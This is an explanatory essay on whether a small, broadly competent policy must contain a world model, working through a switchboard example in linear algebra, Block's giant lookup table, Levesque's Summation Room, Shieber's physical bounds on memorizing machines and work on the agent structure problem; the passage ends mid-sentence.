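# Does a compact, competent policy have to contain a model of its world? Arguments from size, compression and generalization

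## The argument from compactness and what it claims

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. The situation may include the full history and the current goal, so a chess program, a thermostat and a foraging rat all follow policies. Some policies work by prediction. A chess program that searches ahead computes the position each move would lead to and compares the results. To do this, it needs a transition model, which describes what each action does in each state. Other policies go straight from the situation to an action. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning where systems learn from reward, call the first kind model-based and the second model-free.

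Researchers have long disagreed about whether broad competence requires a model. Broad competence here means good performance across far more situations, goals or environments than anyone could list. The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in the 1940s that the mind builds small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events. The roboticist Rodney Brooks held in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise from loops of perception and action with no internal representation. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that systems with no explicit model now handle a wide range of tasks, which lends support to Brooks's view. They also point to growing evidence that such systems learn implicit models.

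The argument from compactness holds that a small system that copes with a vast number of situations cannot have stored an answer for each one, so it must hold some structured representation of its world and work out its answers from that. Philosophers of mind have used this reasoning to defend the possibility of machine understanding. Aaronson (2011) describes this use in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* but does not endorse its conclusion. In AI safety, Ruthenis (2022) argues informally in *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* that an infinite lookup table could imitate an agent perfectly, but that memory and training data are finite, so some part of the system has to model the world where stored responses cannot cover the cases. Ruthenis does not conclude that the system must also search for its actions, since it might get from model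 to action by a process more like a calculator's.

### The steps

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. A lookup table stores a policy as separate entries, one for each situation, with nothing shared between them. The number of situations grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary, so a table with broad competence would be impossibly large.
2. This policy has broad competence, and it is small.
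3. So it is not a lookup table.
4. So it exploits structure in the world.
5. So it represents that structure in parts.
6. So it contains a model of its world, and uses the model to choose its actions.

Each of steps 3 to 6 is an inference that needs its own support. Once "small" is defined, a counting argument rules out the table. The usual measure is description length, the number of bits in the program that implements the policy, which ignores how long the program runs and how much working memory it uses. Another is circuit size, the number of logic gates needed to compute the policy. Limiting the number of gates limits the work done per decision as well as the information stored, so a policy can be small by description length and large by circuit size.

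The step from "not a table" to "exploits structure" is also fairly safe if the conclusion stays modest. A policy much shorter than its table must exploit some pattern in its actions, but that pattern can be very simple. *Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured*, a post from the Dovetail research fellowship, gives an example with a proof. The post treats policies as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states, and lets the environment grow without limit. A finite table eventually runs out of entries and falls back on one default action. An automaton whose performance grows faster than that of every single-action policy therefore cannot be such a table, and it must contain at least two loops that lead to different actions. The loops let it treat infinitely many inputs alike. This structure is proved from behaviour, but the post's author considers it a long way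 from the structure of an agent.

The further claim that the model comes "in parts" is much stronger. A factored representation is an internal state made of separate parts, each tracking one part of the world, so that its size grows with the sum of the parts rather than their product. Compression alone doesn't guarantee this, since a short program might mix everything together. Baum (2004) states the opposing view most boldly in *What is Thought?*, holding that a program effective in the world "can only be compact by virtue of code reuse, factoring into interacting modules", and that these modules capture real concepts. Baum presents this as a conjecture, extrapolated from results in learning theory about how short explanations generalize.

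Hubinger and colleagues (2019) give a well-known defence of the last step, from parts to a model in use, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They argue that a training process biased towards short policies will favour ones that use general features of the task over ones that memorize each output. For example, spelling out every turn through a long, complicated maze takes many bits, while a general path-finding algorithm takes few, so a process that selects for short programs might find an algorithm that solves all mazes even though it only ever trained on one. But they offer this as one way to compress a policy, and in mazes without loops there is an even shorter policy that has no map. The rule "stay against the left wall" always reaches the exit of such a maze eventually. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, uses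 this rule to show why the agent structure problem, the question of when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, needs a diverse class of environments.

### The switchboard

Mazes are hard to count, so the running example is a simpler world. A board has *n* lights and *n* switches. Each switch toggles a fixed set of lights, turning lit ones off and dark ones on. Given the current pattern and the target pattern, the policy outputs which switches to press. The switchboard is similar to *Lights Out*, a handheld puzzle that Tiger Electronics released in 1995, in which each button on a five-by-five grid toggles itself and its neighbours. On the switchboard, a switch can be wired to any set of lights.

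The mathematics is linear algebra over the two-element field, which means ordinary sums with only the numbers 0 and 1 and the rule that 1 + 1 = 0. Berman, Borer and Hungerbühler (2019), in *Lights Out on graphs*, set it up in this way. Write the present pattern as a column *s* of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each lit light, and the wanted pattern as a column *g*. Record the wiring in a matrix *A*, with a 1 in row *i* and column *j* if switch *j* toggles light *i*. Pressing switch *j* then adds column *j* of *A* to the state. Order makes no difference to a sum, and adding the same column twice does nothing, so a plan is simply a column *x* with a 1 for every switch to press. The board ends in the pattern *s* + *Ax*. Setting this equal to *g* and adding *s* to both sides gives

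*Ax* = *s* + *g*.

The right-hand side has a 1 for each light that must change. If *A* has an inverse, the only solution is *x* = *A*⁻¹(*s* + *g*). Marcarini and Morais (2026), in *Lights Out! A game of combinatorics and linear algebra*, prove a similar result for a triangular version of the game: every starting pattern has exactly one solution if and only if the matrix is invertible. Their smallest example with a non-invertible matrix is a triangle of three buttons that all touch one another. All three buttons have the same effect, so only two of the eight patterns have a solution, and each of those has four.

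The switchboard has an invertible *A* so that every task has exactly one right answer. Any two perfect policies therefore behave identically and can differ only internally.

A board with three lights shows how this works. Let switch 1 toggle lights 1 and 2, let switch 2 toggle lights 2 and 3, and let switch 3 toggle all three. Suppose only light 1 has to change. No single switch does that, but switches 2 and 3 together do, because lights 2 and 3 toggle twice and end where they began. Working out the inverse turns the whole policy into these rules:

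- Press switch 1 if exactly one of lights 2 and 3 has to change.
- Press switch 2 if exactly one of lights 1 and 2 has to change.
- Press switch 3 if an odd number of lights have to change.

Someone could follow the rules for years without knowing what any switch does.

Now take *n* = 20, with three lights to each switch. (With two lights to each switch, no press could change whether the number of lit lights is odd or even, so half of all tasks would have no solution.) Here are four programs that give the same answer to every task.

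| Program | What it stores | Stored data at *n* = 20 | Growth with *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | The answer for each pair of present and wanted patterns | 2⁴⁰ rows of 20 bits, about 2.7 terabytes | *n* × 2²ⁿ bits |
| Difference table | The answer for each set of lights that must change | 2²⁰ rows of 20 bits, about 2.6 megabytes | *n* × 2ⁿ bits |
| Inverse matrix | *A*⁻¹ | 400 bits | *n*² bits |
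| Wiring and solver | The lights that each switch toggles | About 200 bits, plus an equation solver | Under 3*n* log₂ *n* bits, plus the solver |

Only the full table is a lookup table in the strict sense. The difference table adds *s* and *g* first and looks up only the result, so each row covers about a million different situations and the table is a million times smaller. It still becomes impractically large as *n* grows. At *n* = 40 it needs about a trillion rows and the full table needs more than a trillion trillion, while the inverse matrix takes 1,600 bits.

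The inverse-matrix program stores 20 rows of 20 bits, one row per switch. As in the rules above, each row specifies which entries of *s* + *g* to add, and the program presses the switch if the sum is 1. The wiring program stores *A* itself. There are 1,140 ways to choose three lights out of 20, so recording one switch's wiring takes a little over 10 bits, and recording the whole board takes about 203. To act, the program sets up the 20 equations in *Ax* = *s* + *g* and solves them by Gaussian elimination, adding equations to one another until each unknown is isolated.

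### What "contains a model" can mean

People disagree about which of these programs contains a model of the board because they mean different things by the words. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, complains that the concept remains loosely defined, covering anything from predictive dynamics models to systems that generate observations and actions together. From here on, "world model" means a transition model unless a source defines it otherwise. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), for example, in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, require only that a network represent the present state of its world in some nontrivial way, and they leave the effects of actions for later work. "Contains" also has three possible meanings, and the verdict on the argument from compactness differs for each.

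**A recoverable model** is a transition model that an outsider can work out from the policy's behaviour. Richens and colleagues use "contain" in this sense. They define a policy as a map from histories and goals to actions, and a world model as any approximation of the environment's transition probabilities with bounded error. They count an agent as containing a world model because an algorithm can extract one from the policy alone. On the switchboard, an outsider who knows that the policy is perfect and that toggles add up can easily extract the model. The outsider gives the policy the goal of changing only light 1, then only light 2, and so on. The 20 responses are the columns of *A*⁻¹, and inverting that matrix gives the wiring.

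The full table passes this test as well as the other programs do, because the test depends only on a program's answers and the table gives the same ones. So if "contains a model" means "has a recoverable model", the enormous table contains one too, and the conclusion follows from competence alone, whatever the program's size. Li and colleagues reject this reading for a related reason. A program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, and they find it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

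**A compressed regularity** is a pattern in the correct actions that shortens the policy, whether or not the policy predicts anything. The difference table uses one such pattern, that the right presses depend only on which lights must change. The inverse matrix uses a far stronger one, that the answer for a set of lights is the sum of the answers for each light alone. Both patterns hold because of how the board works, so it is fair to call them structure in the world. The inverse-matrix program also treats the board in parts, because it handles the lights as 20 separate bits, while the difference table treats each combination as a single item. It therefore satisfies every step of the argument before the last. But it never computes what a press would do, and it contains the wiring only in the sense that a mathematician could derive the wiring from it.

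**A consulted model** is a transition model that the policy contains and uses to predict outcomes when it chooses an action. Only the wiring program has one. Each equation it solves gives the final state of one light as a function of the switches pressed, and the program picks the presses predicted to produce the wanted pattern.

Such a model explains a policy's behavior only if the policy uses it. Li and colleagues describe a network whose internal state has two components. One contains a world model, but the output depends only on the other. Probing the first component would reveal the model, but the model would explain nothing about what the network does. They call a model "causal" only if some aspect of the output depends on it. In the switchboard example, someone could paste the wiring list into the full-table program as a block of data that no instruction reads. The program would then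 store a transition model without using it.

The inverse matrix and the wiring can each be computed from the other, but the wiring is easier to update when the board changes. If an electrician rewires one switch, the wiring program needs only one new record of about 10 bits to be perfect again. The same change can alter dozens of entries scattered through the inverse matrix, and the inverse-matrix program has no procedure for finding which ones. Its owner has to recover the old wiring, correct it and invert the matrix again.

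The words "and uses the model" in the argument's last line require a consulted model, but much of what makes the argument persuasive supports only a recoverable model or a compressed regularity. A writer who switches between these readings can seem to have proved much more than the premises allow. The switchboard's figures also don't show that a limit on size would favour the wiring program. Its data take half as many bits as the inverse matrix, but an equation solver needs more code than a routine that multiplies by a matrix, and at *n* = 20 the extra code could easily use up the 200 bits saved. Elimination on 20 equations also takes a few thousand one-bit operations for each decision, whereas the inverse matrix needs at most 400.

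## The giant lookup table and the reply from size

The switchboard's full table fits on a hard drive at *n* = 20, but the best-known lookup table in philosophy would not fit in the universe. Ned Block described it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to show that behaviour alone cannot settle whether a machine is intelligent. Critics replied that no such table could exist, and some also claimed that a program that behaved the same way and was small enough to exist would need concepts and the ability to reason.

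### Block's machine

In the Turing Test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Block argues against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. He holds that how a system produces its replies also matters, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

The number of strings of sentences that someone could type in an hour is finite, because English has finitely many words. A team of programmers records every such string that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To choose them, the programmers might imagine what Block's fictional Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the recorded strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, it finds the strings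 that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. A variant avoids recording the same openings repeatedly by storing a tree, with a branch for everything the judge might type and one reply on each branch.

Block's machine is a lookup table in the strict sense, with the conversation so far as the situation. If the programmers have done their job, it replies sensibly to anything for an hour, and a longer list of stored conversations would cover a longer test. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since any clever pun it types is one that a programmer thought of beforehand. He adds that it would be just as stupid if a cosmic accident had produced the list, because it lacks intelligence mainly on account of how little processing it does.

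Block extends the example from conversation to action. He imagines a Martian whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain grids of black and white dots. Only finitely many sequences of such pictures fit into a given time, so programmers could in principle list them all and build an unintelligent robot that acts in every situation as a person would. The number of possible inputs grows even faster than it does for conversation. For an hour of conversation, Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and 100 sentences per test, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. A single picture of 100 by 100 dots has about 10³⁰¹⁰ possible settings, though most of them look like static and would never occur. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that excluding the impossible inputs is also hard. A person might remark on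 a passing jet, so whoever compiles the robot's table needs to know which jets could pass, and might end up listing the possible positions of every atom within a light-hour.

### The Summation Room

Block's machine is hard to argue about because nobody knows exactly what a book of good replies would contain. Levesque (2009), in *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, therefore replaced conversation with arithmetic. He was arguing against the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 imagined himself in a room with a book that specifies which Chinese characters to hand back for the ones he receives. People outside take him for a native speaker, but he understands no Chinese. Some critics answered that the system of man and book understands it. Searle replied that he could memorize the book and still not understand Chinese.

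Levesque observes that this depends on the book, because memorizing some books would teach a person Chinese. He argues that any book capable of producing the behaviour would be one of those. To support this, he describes a room where a person who cannot add receives a page with twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return their sum.

Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person uses the first number to choose the chapter, the second to choose the section, and after twenty choices finds the answer. Levesque agrees with Searle that this person is not adding, even after memorizing the book. But Book A needs 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the universe, which Levesque puts at about 10¹⁰⁰ (the usual estimate is nearer 10⁸⁰). A partial copy doesn't help, because a book with 10²⁰ of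 the answers would have only a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of covering a randomly chosen list.

Book B is a pamphlet with a 10 by 10 table and four procedures:

- PROC1 takes two digits and finds their sum in the table.
- PROC2 adds a digit to a three-digit number by using PROC1 three times.
- PROC3 adds a column of twenty digits to the amount carried from the previous column by using PROC2 twenty times.
- PROC4 applies PROC3 to the ten columns from right to left, writing down the last digit of each result and carrying the rest. At the leftmost column it writes down the whole result.

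To add 7 to 158, for instance, PROC2 looks up 7 and 8, which gives 15. It keeps the 5 and looks up the 1 with the middle digit, 5, which gives 06. It keeps the 6 and looks up the 0 with the remaining 1, which gives 01. The answer is 165. For a whole page the person makes 600 lookups in a table of 100 entries, while Book A needed one lookup in a table of 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque says that someone who memorizes Book B has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition and don't realize that the symbols stand for numbers.

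Book C tests whether Book A fails because its table is so big. It comes with a device that stores the sums of all 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, which Levesque put at the limit of what anyone could build in 2009. The person keeps a running total, consults the device once for each number on the page and tracks the carries. Levesque counts this as adding too. It is ordinary addition in base ten billion, where each ten-digit number is a single digit and the device stores the equivalent of the base-ten addition table that schoolchildren memorize.

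He thinks the real difference is how easily a book extends to new cases. Strictly speaking, the user of Book B knows only how to add twenty ten-digit numbers. We credit them with knowing how to add because another page of instructions would let them handle a list of any length, while no extra page would do that for the user of Book A. For the same reason, a person who only had to add two ten-digit numbers, and who read each answer off Book C's device, would not be adding.

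A small book might still get the sums right by some other, devious means. Levesque answers that once the table is too large to store, the only alternative is to take the numbers apart, manipulate the pieces and put the answer together. If such a procedure uses no outside help and works for any list, perhaps after a trivial change, he would call it addition, however bizarre it looked. He compares it to a fast multiplication method that Karatsuba and Ofman published in 1962, which is very different from what children learn at school but which everyone accepts as multiplication.

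This works well for addition because producing sums by a general method is almost the same thing as adding. The difference is larger for other competences. By Levesque's standard, someone who follows the switchboard's inverse matrix knows how to set the lights, but may have no idea what any switch does. Levesque argues that if nobody can fake something as simple as a sum, it is ludicrous to think anybody could fake unrestricted conversation in Chinese. But someone who thinks that understanding Chinese takes more than a general method for producing good replies can accept everything Levesque says about the Summation Room and still agree with Searle.

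We also can't infer much about how a book's procedure works from the book's small size. A small book could have the person count down from each number on the page while counting up from the running total. It would need no addition table, only the rules for writing the next number and the previous one, but the procedure could take 200 billion steps. It would still be addition, but it would have little in common with the procedure in Book B.

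The argument also depends on requiring exact answers. The sum of twenty random ten-digit numbers averages 100 billion, with a standard deviation of about 13 billion. A book containing only the instruction "write 100 billion" would be within 13 percent of the right answer about two-thirds of the time. Conversation is closer to this approximate task, since many replies will satisfy a judge. Block describes Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, which imitated a psychiatrist in a couple of hundred lines of code by picking out keywords such as "father" and returning stock responses. It fooled people in short conversations, though rarely for long if they were trying to expose it.

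### How long a memorizing machine could last

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) calculates how long Block's machine could keep up a conversation if it used the entire universe as memory. He accepts that the machine is logically possible but asks whether it is physically possible. He traces the idea to a 1956 remark by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy.

Shieber assumes that the machine can store one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across. Storing information more finely would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. A cubic metre then holds about 10¹⁰⁵ bits. The part of the universe that could affect a given place is smaller than 10⁷⁹ cubic metres, so the total is below 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰.

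He then estimates how fast conversations multiply. English carries about one bit of information per character, or five per word, because much of a text is predictable from what comes before. At 200 words per minute, a conversation produces 16.7 bits per second, so each additional second multiplies the number of likely conversations by about 100,000. The longest test that a memory of *M* bits can support is therefore about

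*t* = log₂ *M* / 16.7 seconds.

For *M* = 10²⁰⁰ that is 40 seconds, or about 140 words. Since the time depends on the logarithm of the memory, even huge errors in the physics make little difference. A universe that held 10¹²⁰⁰ bits would support a test of about four minutes.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, refined the estimate by including the time that signals take to travel. A memory billions of light years across is no use in a conversation, because most of it is too far away to affect any reply. For a 37-second test, only the region within 37 light-seconds can matter. That smaller region stores fewer bits and so supports a shorter test, which shrinks the useful region again, and the process settles at about 27 seconds. The age of the universe no longer affects the result. Shieber's supplementary calculations give these limits:

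| Memory | Storage density | Longest test |
|---|---|---|
| The whole universe, ignoring signal delays | One bit per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds |
| The largest region whose signals arrive in time | One bit per Planck volume | About 27 seconds |
| The same, using the stricter limit that quantum gravity sets by surface area | One bit per unit of Planck area | About 18 seconds |
| A ball with a radius of one mile | A terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

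Shieber's summary for general readers, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), puts the limit at a few seconds at most. That is closer to the limit for the mile-wide ball than to the limit for the universe.

These limits apply to a machine with a stored reply for every likely conversation. A machine that happened to store only the conversations the judge tries could be tiny, so Shieber also uses random sampling to generalize from those conversations to untried ones. If a machine could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the probability that it would succeed in more than three-quarters of *k* randomly chosen ones is below e^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for *k* = 100 and about 1 in 10²⁷ for *k* = 1,000.

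The argument is weakest in its assumption that the judge chooses questions at random. Real judges have habits, and a designer who could predict their questions would need a far smaller table. Shieber warns that a rigged demonstration can convince an onlooker while proving nothing, because only the judge knows whether the questions were chosen freely. If the judge does vary the questions, the calculation is persuasive, and it implies that any machine able to chat for an hour is doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's objection, not to have shown that the Turing Test is sufficient for intelligence.

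### What the missing table is supposed to prove

Some of Searle's critics draw a much bigger conclusion. According to Aaronson, they agree that a giant table would understand nothing, but argue that if a compact, efficient program passed the Turing Test, we would have to explain its compactness by supposing that it contained representations of abstract concepts, capacities for learning and reasoning, and much else that we expect to find in a mind. Baum's conjecture about modules that capture real concepts makes a similar leap for programs that act in the world.

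Aaronson finds the reply to Searle extremely interesting because it would give metaphysical importance to the difference between polynomial and exponential growth. A small program would have a mind because of its size, while a larger program with identical behaviour would not. He is reluctant to take a position on that. He uses the table for a more limited argument. The table for a bounded conversation is finite, so a computer program with the right behaviour exists in the mathematical sense. Anyone who says that no computer could pass the test must therefore argue that the required time, memory or program length would be astronomical. In 2011, Aaronson saw little hope of proving such a bound, when mathematicians could not even prove that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve.

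The critics' conclusion would be hard to prove too. A proof would first need a sufficiently precise definition of "concept", and would then have to show that no compact program could pass the test without concepts. Aaronson reports an inference to the best explanation, and the best explanation of compactness is sometimes simple, as it is for the inverse matrix.

Block had anticipated the objection from size. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so he needed only a coherent example, even if it was physically impossible. He also speculated that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, so that the recordings could fit inside a head. Shieber answers that the limit from quantum gravity holds however finely matter divides. That rules out fitting the recordings inside a head, but it doesn't affect Block's logical point that a coherent example is enough.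 The argument from compactness is compatible with that point, because it concerns policies that are already known to be small.

Block's second reply, which matters more here, is to an amended definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly while avoiding an exponential explosion. Block says this amendment gives him what he wanted, because the new condition is about what goes on inside the machine. He also thinks the condition would count some machines as intelligent that aren't. A computer might work out what you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body, or the state of every neuron. It could run for a year on the same equations that it uses for an hour, so it avoids the explosion, yet Block suggests that it isn't thinking. Block has since told Shieber that these remarks went too far. Even so, they show that a program can consult a model of the wrong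 thing. The particle simulator predicts a body in detail, and any model it has of the topics under discussion is there only because the simulated brain has one.

There is also a lot of room between the full table and a mind. Block suggests a hybrid of a few conversation trees and a bag of tricks like ELIZA's, which might postpone the explosion for long enough to match an ordinary, easily bored human. McDermott objects that this underestimates the size of the tree. Even if the judge types at most 500 characters at a time and sticks mainly to common words, he counts about 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs for a single turn, and over fifty exchanges the tree would have more than 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ nodes. (His figures are larger than Shieber's because he includes strings of words that nobody would be likely to type.)

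McDermott gives an example of a trick for shrinking the tree. Suppose the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and asks about it later. The full tree needs separate branches for Pradeep, Fred and Michio that are identical except for the name. A program can merge them all by storing the name in a single location. This compresses a regularity, and it is also a small piece of real programming. As McDermott puts it, "one man's tricks are another man's trade", and he thinks nobody could shrink the tree enough without solving serious research problems about language and knowledge. If he is right, the tricks would eventually add up to something Block might not want to call unintelligent. But he bases this on the lack of any realistic alternative, and offers no theorem about what small programs must contain.

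Savova and Peshkin (2007), in *Is the Turing Test Good Enough?*, argue that nobody could construct Block's table and that a suitable test would expose a machine that relied on one. According to Levesque, their reason is that the right replies depend on a changing natural, social and cultural environment, so nobody could fix them in advance. Block answers a similar worry by saying that the machine could imitate an intelligent castaway who has heard no news for 25 years. More generally, the table could handle a changing world by having separate entries for everything the machine might have observed. That would make the table even larger, so the objection would again be about size.

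### A table made from a mind

Block's argument assumes that a table obviously has no mind. McDermott challenges this by asking where the table came from. If a vast team of actors had composed the replies, he thinks the machine would merely be transmitting their thoughts after a delay, so he sets such tables aside. He starts with a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind well enough to talk as she does. The program repeatedly reads the judge's message, works out a reply, updates its beliefs and waits for the next message.

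The test lasts an hour, so the loop repeats a limited number of times, and the judge can type only a limited number of things at each turn. An automatic procedure could therefore rewrite the program as follows.

1. Replace the loop with a long series of copies, one for each turn.
2. Divide each copy into separate branches, one for each message the judge might send.
3. On each branch the messages and beliefs are now known in advance, so work out the reply beforehand and keep only the result.

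The result is equivalent to Block's table. Each step is a small change of the sort that ordinary compilers routinely make when they translate and speed up programs, and none alters the program's output. McDermott sees no plausible point at which the program stops being intelligent, and concludes that nobody can dismiss the possibility that the table is intelligent.

A change can be real without having a sharp boundary, as the switchboard shows. Suppose we run the wiring program on all 2²⁰ sets of lights that might have to change, store the answers, and then delete the wiring and the equation solver, leaving only the difference table. The table still has a recoverable model, because the behaviour is the same throughout, but it has no consulted model, because all the predicting was done before the first task arrived. The consulted model disappeared gradually as stored answers replaced calculations,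 which is why McDermott can't find the point where it vanished. Whether intelligence disappears with it depends on whether being intelligent requires working things out at the time of acting, and Block and McDermott disagree about that.

The rewriting also makes the program far larger. A tight size limit would prevent that, but a program could still store answers to the most common tasks and use the wiring for the rest.

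## What a bound on size rules out

### Counting policies

Almost none of the policies that are possible in a world have a short program. Suppose the world has *X* situations and *m* actions. A policy picks one action for each situation, so there are *m*^*X* policies. Programs are strings of bits, and the number of strings with at most *k* bits is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^*k*, which is just under 2^(*k*+1). Each program implements at most one policy, so programs of at most *k* bits cover less than a fraction

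2^(*k*+1) / *m*^*X*

of all the policies there are.

The three-light switchboard has 64 situations (eight present patterns times eight wanted ones) and eight possible answers to each, so there are 8⁶⁴, or 2¹⁹², policies. Programs of up to 100 bits implement fewer than 2¹⁰¹ of them, less than one in 10²⁷. On the board with 20 lights, even programs of up to a terabyte implement almost none of the policies. In general, fewer than one policy in 500 has a program even ten bits shorter than its full table.

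So compact policies are rare. But the count includes incompetent policies as well as competent ones, and "always press switch 1" is about as compact as a policy can be. The pattern that makes a policy compact can also be undetectable in practice. Cryptographers use programs that expand a few hundred random bits into a long stream that no known efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. A policy that took its actions from such a stream would be compact, but its only pattern might be the program that generates it.

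### The smallest possible table

Counting shows that short programs are rare, but a short program could still be a small table with compressed entries. In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Alfred Harwood (2025) works out how small a table can get. A table grows with every input it has to cover, while a program that computes the function stays the same length, like Levesque's pamphlet for adding. So if we know a program's length, we can rule out a table by testing the program on enough inputs.

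Harwood counts a program as a lookup table if it stores a representation of each input and its output, and searches the list for the input it receives. The entries can be in code. Suppose there are *M* entries in all, half of them inputs and half outputs. Some may repeat, for instance when several inputs share an output. If entry *i* appears *c*ᵢ times and its codeword has *l*ᵢ bits, the table takes

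*L* = Σ *c*ᵢ*l*ᵢ bits.

Frequent entries should get the shortest codewords, but not all codewords can be short, because the program has to split a long run of bits back into entries without separators. This is possible only if the codeword lengths satisfy the Kraft–McMillan inequality, Σ 2^(−*l*ᵢ) ≤ 1. A one-bit codeword uses half of the allowed total, a two-bit codeword a quarter, and so on.

The smallest table spends the whole budget, so the task is to minimize *L* while the sum equals exactly 1. Lagrange multipliers, the standard method for such problems, give *c*ᵢ = λ ln 2 × 2^(−*l*ᵢ), with the same constant λ for every entry. Adding up over all the entries turns the left side into *M* and the right side into λ ln 2. So *c*ᵢ = *M* × 2^(−*l*ᵢ), the best length is *l*ᵢ = log₂(*M*/*c*ᵢ), and the smallest table takes

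*L*min = Σ *c*ᵢ log₂(*M*/*c*ᵢ) bits.

For example, a table with four inputs and four different outputs has eight distinct entries of three bits each, or 24 bits. If all four inputs share one output, that output appears four times and needs only one bit each time, so the total falls to 16. Harwood therefore advises anyone who wants to rule out a table quickly to choose inputs that should give varied outputs.

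His own example is a function that appends a thousand zeros to whatever string it receives. Suppose a program of a million bits seems to compute this function, and every input and output in the test is different. Each entry then appears once, and the bound becomes *M* log₂ *M*. This reaches a million when *M* is about 63,000, so about 31,500 correct answers rule out a table. Shorter programs need less testing. If the switchboard's inverse-matrix program took 2,000 bits including its code, about 125 correct answers with no repeated entries would be enough.

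The bound leaves out the code that searches the table and decodes its entries, so a real table of this kind would be larger. But it also assumes that the table stores its inputs, and many tables don't. The switchboard's difference table stores only answers, because each row's position identifies its input. It takes half as many bits as Harwood's formula gives. This changes the numbers more than the conclusion, since a table of answers also grows with the number of inputs it covers.

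Harwood points out that passing the test doesn't prove that a program computes the intended function, because it might compute a different one that agrees on the inputs somebody tried. The test also doesn't rule out tables in working memory, since a short program can unpack itself into a table when it starts.

### Programs that are partly tables

Readers of Harwood's post questioned how sharp the line is between tables and other programs. One asked about a program that can check an answer but can't work one out, so it tries every possible answer until one passes. Harwood replied that such a program must calculate the right answer somewhere to check it, but the reader was thinking of someone who solves an equation by trying every number.

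The switchboard has a program like that. It stores the wiring, goes through the million combinations of switches, predicts the lights each would produce, and stops when it finds the wanted pattern. This program is short and isn't a table. It checks each combination by predicting the outcome, so it has a consulted model, although it may need a million predictions to make one decision.

Another reader suggested shrinking the index. A program could divide the input by the length of the table and use the remainder to choose a row, or use a hash function to scramble the input into a short number. It would return something for every input, even those that nobody stored. Harwood had assumed that a table returns an error, or at least a wrong answer, for anything outside its list. He answered that such a program uses a table but is not just a table. For example, a program could compute the square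 of a number's last digit by finding that digit and looking up its square in a table with ten rows. Harwood counts that as really computing the function, because the first step relies on something true about the function. A hash function unrelated to the task would put inputs with different right answers in the same row, so the program would get many of them wrong.

The reader also proposed counting distinct outputs instead of inputs. Harwood agreed that this number limits any argument that a program never uses a table. The limit is severe for policies, because most have few actions. A chess program chooses among a few thousand possible moves at most, so whatever it calculates first, it could always finish by looking up its move in a small table.

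A third reader doubted that the distinction matters, since calculating a function is for most purposes just a very good way to compress its table. Harwood replied that a finite table must fail somewhere if the possible inputs outnumber its entries, so it will eventually behave differently from a program that calculates the function. Knowing which of the two an AI system uses could help people predict what it will do in untested situations. The reader accepted this but thought that which algorithm a program uses nearly always matters more than whether it is a table, and that almost all real programs are mixtures. Harwood saw no substantive disagreement, since his bound rules out only one of very many kinds of program.

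### The agent structure problem

Harwood did this work in a fellowship on agent foundations run by Alex Altair. Lookup tables kept coming up there as a counterexample to the broader idea that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure. The fellowship's wiki page, *Agent structure problem*, calls this idea a "pre-formal conjecture".

Scott Garrabrant posed the question in 2019. He did not think a giant lookup table directly refuted the idea, because perhaps only an agent could find a table that behaves like an agent. In his longer version, the agent-like architecture may be in the program, its causal history, or the process that brought it to someone's attention. McDermott's table, which an automatic procedure derives from a model of Aunt Bertha's mind, would satisfy this version. But the argument from compactness concerns what the policy itself contains, so an architecture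 in the policy's past does not support it.

John Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, considers a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of their possible states. He wants a proof that such a system very probably contains a world model and a search process, with a probability that approaches 1 as the model's size or its optimization power grows. He mentions size mainly to allow arguments from compression. He also requires the world model and the search process to be separate subsystems, each exchanging information with the rest of the system only through a narrow interface. A theorem showing only that the system behaves as if it had these parts would not be enough.

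Alex Flint objected in the comments that modelling and planning can be thoroughly mixed together. He described a program that stores only a current plan, which it improves by repeatedly sampling possible models of the world. It never stores a best model or a set of likely ones. Given enough time, it arrives at the same plan as a program that models first and plans afterwards, but someone with only the machine code might be unable to tell which part was the model. Flint's program generally needs more computation, and he thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version has to separate modelling from planning. A limit on description length can't prove this, because description length doesn't measure running time.

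Altair made the most detailed attempt at a precise statement. By an agent he means, roughly, a policy with a world model that it updates from observations, a planner that uses the model to predict the outcomes of possible actions, and a representation of values that selects among those outcomes. He imagines running every policy in every environment of some diverse class for *t* steps and keeping only the ones that perform well enough and are short enough:

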